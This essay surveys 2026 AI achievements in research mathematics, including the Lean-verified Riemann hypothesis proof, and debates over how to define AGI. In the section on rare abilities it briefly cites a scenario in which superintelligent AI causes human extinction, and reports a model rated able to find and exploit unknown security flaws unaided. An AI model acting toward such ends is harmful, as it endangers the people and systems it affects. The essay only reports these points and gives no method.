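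On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by search than a general proof. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired fourteen others, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

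For most of these results, people did little beyond choosing the problem. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Outsiders couldn't examine the process closely, since OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", as quoted in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

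Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, posed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only briefly. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. People had solved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

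OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain computations must be, and a construction of the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. The construction relates to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Lean had verified the mathematics and computer science results, while experts were still reviewing the physics result.

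### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part exactly 1/2. This controls how regularly the primes are spaced. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

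|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C√x log x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards.

OpenAI's 6 October release included a Lean-checked proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (RH). It rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for primes up to 10²⁴ is at most about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the weaker version something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

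On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the central idea. Decades ago Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His method uses polynomials with a root that is repeated many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge credits Claude with the step of imitating one using a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof has to control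 a sum over primes, and the chain's length grows like the square root of the sum's length.

Alpöge did much more than write a single prompt. He chose the problem, had prepared for it since he was a student, and steered the work towards a promising analogy. Claude then did technical work in areas that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. Torres quotes no estimate of how far either could have got alone, and we can't estimate that from one success.

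Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after checking four things:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
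- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own checker and several independently written ones accepted the proof.

The volunteers ran the last check on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

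A readable version has been harder to produce. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. He expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and in one sense they did. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. By the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

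Shorter code still doesn't explain the proof to a person. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to explain it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a 265-page draft by 22 November. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. But it leaves the inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen hypotheses and taking what it needs from the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation on 2 December, building on Rubinstein's account and the shorter Lean proof, but left one of the arithmetic bounds underived. Both are useful guides to a proof that Lean has already checked, but neither is a complete proof that a person could read in full.

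### Uneven ability and borrowed ideas

In the interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps, but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. Their knowledge of those fields matched an expert's, but they seemed to look for a result in the literature and add a step or two of reasoning. He said they hadn't solved problems that needed creativity. He thought the biggest obstacle was the length of the work, since no model could do a task that takes a person six months.

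The results since then have answered much of this. The most spectacular proofs of the year were in number theory, one of the two fields he singled out as weak. The evidence on creativity is more mixed, partly because nobody has a good definition of it. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in two of the October papers. The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Seeing where else an existing trick would work is a large part of what mathematicians do.

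Some of the problems OpenAI's models solved were probably easy ones that only looked hard, especially as the company could try thousands of problems and publish the ones that worked. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggested to Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem with a reputation for difficulty, so nobody notices the simple solution. Such neglect is a poor explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had attacked. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky also points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test of AI, rather than choosing it after a machine had solved it.

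Litt himself gave a reason not to make too much of unevenness, which is that mathematicians are uneven too. He doubted that anyone else could prove exactly the theorems he proves, and he knew of people much better at mathematics overall who probably couldn't have proved some of them as quickly. A department doesn't expect its geometer to do combinatorics. Weakness in some fields therefore counts less against a claim to match an academic mathematician than weakness on some axes counts against a claim of median human level on everything.

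Reliability is a more practical problem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité describes using models a lot in research to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, but says they "still need considerable supervision". When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically, because models can share the same blind spots. Idrissi was describing the models on sale in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for many of their best results, so an ordinary user's experience may lag behind what AI can do, though it still fairly reflects what most mathematicians have.

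### Understanding, and the work that comes before a theorem

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, builds on this view in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He argues that outsiders have mistaken the proof for the hard part, and that the profession's system of rewards reflects the same mistake.

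Bessis's example is a theorem of his own in Garside theory, a branch of algebra. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was straightforward to state and took a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. To do this, he slightly generalized the axioms behind about a dozen earlier papers. One of the new definitions later helped him solve a well-known conjecture, and that solution made his reputation. Bessis describes himself, when he solved the conjecture, as a "social parasite" on his earlier self who wrote the definitions.

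One reply to Bessis is that he is describing a change in how mathematicians are judged. He says himself that they have long given the best jobs to the people who proved the hardest theorems, and little credit for definitions or exposition. By that standard AI has done extremely well, and it would be odd to discover only now that the standard was wrong. But part of Bessis's argument still holds. Proofs may have been a sensible way to judge people only because, until recently, hardly anyone could find a hard proof without understanding the subject. If machines can do so, a theorem is weaker evidence of the rest of a mathematician's skill in a machine than in a person.

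There is a little evidence that AI can produce ideas for others to build on. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers escape a set of divisibility conditions. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cited that paper, and they link to a follow-up. The chain of theta lifts may prove useful too. But these are techniques, whereas a theory such as Bessis's changes which questions people think to ask, and its value usually takes years to become clear. In the published attempts, people also gave the models problems that had already been stated, so the models had little opportunity to show any talent for theory they may have.

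### Does a proof count if nobody can read it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine could check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true. In *After Math* they conclude that OpenAI had given an answer on Navier–Stokes but not yet a real solution, which requires both kinds of proof. They make the same case about Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

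They don't deny that Lean gives certainty, and they accept that an intelligible argument without rigour is just as serious a failure. On the same day as Alpöge's proof, for example, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

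Mathematicians already accept some theorems without following every step. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof depends on a computer working through far too many cases for anyone to check by hand, but mathematicians still regard the theorem as proved. People can explain the strategy of that proof, though, while in early December they were only beginning to be able to do so for the Riemann proof. Whether to call it a "proof" in the meantime is mostly a matter of terminology. The Riemann hypothesis is true, Lean has verified it, and mathematicians can now use it without listing it as an assumption.

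The dispute does affect the milestone. Someone who settled the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't explain how would have shown extraordinary ability, but would still be unable to give the seminar. AI isn't quite in that position, because models have also helped to write the explanations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three of November's AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler paper is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper follows a clear strategy but needs rewriting to a professional standard. The Riemann proof comes last, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time, though he thought having a human author to ask would help. Mathematicians had worked on all three alongside the AI, so the models alone can't account for the differences.

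Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, gives a practical reason to want more than answers. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), he argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. An engineer who could ask a machine for theorems might well ask for the wrong ones. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, raises the alternative of leaving AI to understand and apply the ideas as well. He mentions this as a consequence of giving up on human understanding, which he wants to keep central. Still, the alternative shows that Cohn's argument is about what people need. A model that could use its own theorems to find the next useful one would have the kind of understanding that matters for research, even if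 it couldn't share it with anyone.

### Tao's worry about the field

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists state that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object to how AI companies are using that ability.

Tao is concerned about what happens to mathematics afterwards. On 3 September, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) took Navier–Stokes as an example. A solution would make little difference to weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. The problem was valuable mainly because working on it was likely to produce new methods. Tao had hoped that mathematicians would use AI to solve it in a way that led to further progress, but he feared a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further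 advances". In October, according to Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI*, he warned that AI was producing proofs faster than people could understand them. He was particularly worried about young researchers, and wanted changes in how mathematicians evaluate and publish discoveries.

András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with part of this outlook, without naming anyone, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. His goal is more public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. That seems right for theorems, since a true result is worth having however it is found. But it doesn't address Tao's point about methods. A problem has only one first solution, and if that solution is unreadable,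 people may lose their main reason to keep working on the problem.

Some proposed remedies aim to close this gap. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos as 3Blue1Brown, proposes that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" as they have for a new proof. OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data", and for its late-October release it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

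### The typical mathematician and the best one

How AI compares depends on which mathematician one has in mind.

| Step | Against a typical academic mathematician | Against the best |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | ahead | equal to the highest possible score |
| Hard questions with known answers | ahead, especially across many fields | probably ahead, though nobody has tested a comparable group |
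| New publishable theorems | ahead in number and range | ahead in number and range |
| Famous open problems | far ahead | ahead on several, usually with some human help |
| Choosing worthwhile questions | not measured | not measured |
| Building theories | not measured | not shown |
| Explaining results | mixed, and often in need of an expert | behind |

The third and fourth rows have no proper human baseline. Nobody has given 4,000 open problems to a sample of mathematicians with a few hours for each, though a typical mathematician would presumably solve almost none. The model's 9% success rate also cannot be compared directly with a mathematician's, because mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of solving and often change the question halfway through. The evidence for putting AI ahead is that it has proved theorems, across a huge range of subjects, that specialists in those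 subjects had tried and failed to prove.

AI has therefore passed academic mathematician level in the minimal sense. It isn't known whether AI has reached that level in the fuller sense, which includes everything a typical mathematician does in research. The remaining steps are ones that mathematicians without famous theorems do every week, such as finding a question of the right size for a doctoral student or explaining at the blackboard why an approach fails.

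Choosing questions may be the last of these to be settled, because people disagree about what a good choice is. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Aaronson, who published the essay, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a "final stronghold" for people. If "interesting" means interesting to people, they have the last word by definition, but a model could still learn to predict their verdict. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the top 500 open problems, ranked by AI systems. Ranking questions that people have already asked is easier than thinking of a good new one. A fair test would have models and mathematicians each propose new questions, and have specialists judge them without knowing who proposed which.

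## Should a definition of AGI demand what only a few people can do?

Hardly anyone can prove a new theorem in number theory. Many definitions of AGI include this ability, sometimes unintentionally, because they require a system that can do "any task a human can do". The phrase can mean any task a typical person can do or any task that at least one person can do.

### Two readings of one phrase

Under the typical-person reading, a machine qualifies as AGI if it can do every task that an ordinary person can do. Under the whole-of-humanity reading, it must be able to do every task that at least one person can do, including the tasks of surgeons, concert violinists and number theorists.

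No human meets the whole-of-humanity standard, because no one person can do everything that other people can. People speak about 7,000 languages, for example, and even exceptional linguists learn only a few dozen. If the tasks include beating a chess grandmaster or settling a famous conjecture, the machine has to match the best human in every field.

Well-known definitions leave open whether AGI must do what only a few people can. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, once described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues quote this line in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and argue that people confuse two ideas of human generality. One is the wide range of an average educated person, who can plan, move around, think abstractly and understand what they see. The other is humanity's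 ability to specialise in almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics, even though each adult has time for only one or two such careers.

"Can do" is also ambiguous, since it can mean being able to do something now or being able to learn it. For example, few school leavers can wire a house, but many could learn to. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by this difference.

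### The case for a low bar

Until recently, people were the only known examples of general intelligence. A definition that excludes most people is therefore wrong, just as a definition of "bird" would be if it excluded sparrows. Yet people have proposed tests for AGI such as writing a bestseller from a one-paragraph prompt, or beating a human lawyer in court.

Supporters of a low bar also worry about public debate. If AGI requires genius, people can call it a "human-level" milestone and then dismiss it as remote because current models can't do what Einstein did. The public would have no named milestone for the progress made before that point, and little warning of what might follow. A machine that matches or beats the best people at everything doesn't need the name AGI, on this view, because "superintelligence" already describes it. Some supporters use a scale with five labels:

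| Label | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | reason as well as a typical person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning |
| Strong AGI | do everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | do everything that any human can do, as well as the best humans |
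| Strong ASI | far exceed the best humans |

In 2025, supporters of this scale thought that baby AGI already existed and weak AGI was close.

The argument from examples works well against the whole-of-humanity reading, but it shows only that ordinary people should count as generally intelligent. It doesn't follow that a machine should count because it matches their scores on some set of tests. A person who reasons well in an exam will almost certainly remember taking it, so the examiner needn't check that, but somebody does have to check it for a machine.

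"Strong AGI" also conflicts with the supporters' own principle. Most people are below the median on at least one broad ability, so a definition that requires everything the average person can do excludes most humans. The principle better fits "weak AGI" or a definition that sets a modest minimum for every ability.

The argument about warning could support either side. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler complains that announcing AGI makes it sound as if the world will change overnight, when "my computer still can't automatically get my mom home from the airport". If people hear that AGI is here and then notice no difference, they may pay less attention to the next announcement.

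### Do the achievements and dangers come from rare abilities?

One objection to a low bar is that people with unusual abilities did most of what makes human intelligence impressive, such as inventing the transistor and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is that for years before ChatGPT, people read about AGI as something that might transform science or cause a catastrophe. If "AGI" now means a machine about as capable as an office worker, those readers will misunderstand what has been built.

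Supporters of a low bar reply that the best-known warnings were about superintelligence. That was the title and subject of Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book, and in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, superintelligent AI causes human extinction. The history of the term "AGI" doesn't settle how high the bar should be. Gubrud's 1997 definition set the human brain as the standard, but his examples were ordinary skilled jobs. Since then, people do seem to have started using the term for more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI.

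Large effects often don't require rare abilities, though the objection also assumes they do. One more average clerk changes very little, but a company could run a million copies of software that does an average clerk's work. The copies would run day and night, each costing less than a clerk's wage, and would change the labour market even if none of them ever produced an original idea.

Some dangers do depend on rare abilities, but a system can have those without being generally capable. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cybersecurity risk. This means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Very few people can do that. The same week, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted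 that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do. If the rating and the prediction are both right, Astra gained a dangerous ability before it met even a low bar for AGI. This is a reason to test for particular dangers directly and not wait for either milestone.

### Figuring out what one doesn't know

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the emphasis on what a system can already do. He sees the mark of AGI as the ability to work out for itself how to do an unfamiliar task. A model trained on the world's textbooks can pass many exams without showing this ability. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning rests on a similar idea.

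Supporters of a low bar mostly agree, which is why even "baby AGI" has to solve unfamiliar problems. They object that Byrnes expects a machine to do it at the level of a human genius. Someone who works out how to use a new phone or learns a new job is figuring out what they didn't know, as Einstein was. A definition can require this kind of ability but only in the amount the median person has.

A harder question is how long the learning has to last. A person who solves a puzzle today will usually be quicker at a similar one next week, and people master a profession by accumulating thousands of such gains. Many AI systems instead keep notes that they can read later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, and that what matters is whether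 it can learn from you and adapt to your needs. That is reasonable if notes are enough. They are good for recording a client's preferences, but it's less clear that they can replace the practised judgement of someone who has done a job for ten years.

By Byrnes's standard, AI's mathematical results count for more than its exam results. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so Claude couldn't have remembered a proof. But general intelligence should involve figuring things out in many areas, and success in one field, however difficult, can't establish that.

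### The median person after a month of training

Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so the median person can't play at all. Yet it would be odd to call a machine generally intelligent if it couldn't learn to play a passable game. One proposal therefore compares AI with the median person after a month of training, on every task that people do with a computer. For chess, it suggests a rating of about 1,000, which is well above the untrained median but far below the best players. Under the standard rating formula, a player at that level could expect to score about one point in 5,600 games against a grandmaster rated 2,500.

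This removes much of the effect of what people happen to have studied. Experimenters could also measure it, at some expense, by training volunteers. A sensible refinement would be to give the machine whatever training a person would need, since no outsider could know a company's confidential procedures on the first day.

The length of the training is arbitrary, though, and it determines which abilities count. A month is enough to learn simple bookkeeping, but not to become a doctor. The median person still couldn't prove a publishable theorem after a month of number theory, so the proposal doesn't require AGI to do research mathematics. Equal training is also hard to define, because a model can get through more practice problems in a month than a person could in a lifetime.

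If "every" task means that the machine must have all the skills at once, the standard again excludes every individual human. Learning 500 tasks at a month each would take a person more than 40 years, and they would forget some of the early ones. It makes more sense to let an examiner choose any task, allow a month for training, and then test that task alone. By definition, half of people would pass on each task, and the result would measure the ability to learn rather than accumulated skills.

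### The lowest bar and the highest

Agüera y Arcas sets one of the lowest bars in the debate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026, repeating the view he and Peter Norvig had published in 2023. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader set of abilities. You can ask a language model for almost anything, and current models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

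Language doesn't play this role in people. Some patients with brain damage can't understand or produce words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. That may be true, but being able to ask a model anything doesn't guarantee a useful answer. His definition usefully separates a language model from a chess program, but an employer can't use it to judge whether the model is ready for a job.

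Two other pioneers of AGI research disagree with him. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from much less reading. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But Goertzel is an expert with decades of experience, and a typical person couldn't do everything that Astra does for him. His complaint therefore counts against Astra only if the bar for AGI is well above the median human level.

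Hassabis's definition of AGI is one of the most demanding. He told the Wall Street Journal in October that real AGI needs the full range of human cognition and original thought, according to QbitAI's Chinese report on the interview, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). He regards high scores on fixed benchmarks such as GPQA as progress on narrow tasks. In February he had proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which developers would train a model only on scientific knowledge from before 1901, then see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 papers without hints. Those papers introduced special relativity, explained the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion, and led to E = mc².

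Every physicist alive in 1905 except Einstein would have failed this test. The model would have less to work with than he did, because his paper on the photoelectric effect drew on experiments that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. Developers also can't give the test to an existing model, which has already read about relativity. They would have to train a new one on the much smaller quantity of text that survives from before 1901, and if it failed, they might not know whether it lacked originality or enough training text.

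The test does measure an ability that exams miss, that of forming a new theory when nobody has stated the problem. As with Byrnes's standard, one could test the same kind of ability at a lower level, for example by asking for an idea good enough for a doctoral thesis. Hassabis doesn't think his standard is far off, though. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years. In September, his company had described AGI as close, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

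### September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Brockman said "I think we're there", but left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person would. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports his view that AGI has come piece by piece, not in the single big moment he once expected. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Without a human baseline, the score doesn't show how Astra compares with a typical office worker.

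In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman was vaguer about which model would qualify. He said it might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there" OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting when other people would be satisfied, so he didn't need a threshold of his own. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had also made AGI a contractual trigger, but Siegler quotes Brockman as saying that this was no longer so, and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

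Huang was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Crusoe's head had called the site's home city "the birthplace of AGI". Fortune (2026) reports that the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since Nvidia had supplied the chips and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, but that doesn't make his claim false.

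His other statements are a better reason for doubt. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He also said then that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless. Given these statements, it is hard to see what new standard Astra could have met in September.

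The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web credits Brockman with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase leaves much undefined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans it referred to, what the systems were smarter at, and with what tools. She also objected to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because which work counts as "economically valuable" depends on what a society chooses to reward. She saw no basis for calling Astra AGI, since nobody had a stable enough definition to judge it by.

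Walsh told the same outlet he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. Even the people who run ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind much of the excitement, said they weren't claiming that Astra was AGI. The AGI Society urged caution about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came out in the same week. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, so the result shows what OpenAI's systems can do together and only partly supports a claim about Astra.

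The consultancy Forrester was among the few to state a standard. It published its criteria in August 2025, and in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* it judged that Astra met them. The criteria require software that can learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. At the first of four stages, the software need only be effective within a specific field and under close supervision. Forrester deserves credit for committing itself in advance, but it is odd to call a system general when it works in one field under supervision. Forrester also concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run".

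| Verdict | Who holds it | What the verdict relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrived with language models | Agüera y Arcas | breadth, at almost any level of skill |
| Astra is AGI, but barely competent | Forrester | learning, collaboration and tool-building in one field, under supervision |
| AGI is arriving about now | Brockman | "most people's" threshold, which he left unspecified |
| AGI has arrived | Huang | no stated standard |
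| Astra probably isn't AGI | Walsh | every human cognitive ability, including a child's |
| AGI is two to three years away | Hassabis | the full human range, plus original thought |
| Nobody can yet say | Johnson | a stable definition, which she thinks is missing |

Some sceptics reject the claim without setting a high bar. Walsh's example is an eight-year-old, and the median adult would pass that test easily. His verdict depends on allowing no gaps, so one simple task that Astra can't do would disqualify it. Supporters of the claim need a rule that lets great strength in some areas make up for such failures. Aguilera Briones found the same pattern in a simplified version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported it. Outperforming a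 well-educated adult on many tasks is far easier than doing so on all of them, though the comparison makes the claim sound strong.

Marcus has supported both kinds of standard. He co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark. But in answering Huang, he referred to ten tasks he had set out with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The ten include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of those three, which almost no human could do. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the ten tasks, but Marcus could have answered Huang without them. Hendrycks and colleagues'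 definition requires long-term memory and reliable recall, and Huang offered no evidence that Astra had either.

### Dropping the term

Altman, whose 2022 definition popularized the median-human standard for AGI, now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, but he still uses the term. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him telling customers that he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". That is a much higher bar than being a median co-worker.

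Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to abandon AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and they seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, because ordinary chess software beats him easily.

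Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean succeeding in every possible environment. They hold that a brain is general because, like an idealised computer, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but few people who call humans general mean to deny it. If "general" means "about as broad as a person", a definition based on people is consistent, contrary to what Goldfeder and colleagues claim, though it is narrower than the word suggests.

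They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method beats all others when you average over every possible problem. Most of these problems have no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system that does most of them well. Specialised systems can still be better at a given task, as AlphaFold was at predicting the shapes of proteins. But a general-purpose model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in May 2026, which is some evidence that specialised systems won't be best at every task.

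They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Speed of learning is worth measuring, and the proposal doesn't require a system to have every skill in advance. But "any task humans can do" is the same ambiguous phrase as before. If it means exceeding the best human at each task, the new goal is well beyond most definitions of AGI. The proposal also leaves "useful" undefined, so researchers would still have to agree on which tasks to test.

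## Does ordinary human intelligence extend up to research mathematics?

Few people try to prove a new theorem, so the small number who succeed is weak evidence that the rest couldn't. An ordinary adult can reason, remember, plan and learn from mistakes, and with training these abilities may be enough for research mathematics. The corresponding claim about machines is that a system with the general cognition of a median adult could do research mathematics, given enough training and time.

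If ordinary human intelligence extends up to research mathematics, the two milestones are close together. A developer with a system at median human level could take it to academic mathematician level by teaching it more mathematics. If ordinary intelligence doesn't extend that far, the developer would also need a system that thinks better, and building one might take years.

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett considers a similar claim, that most people could learn anything the top people have learned if they really tried. If this is true, even a slow learner could become a mathematician, as long as a working life is long enough.

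### Einstein and the village idiot

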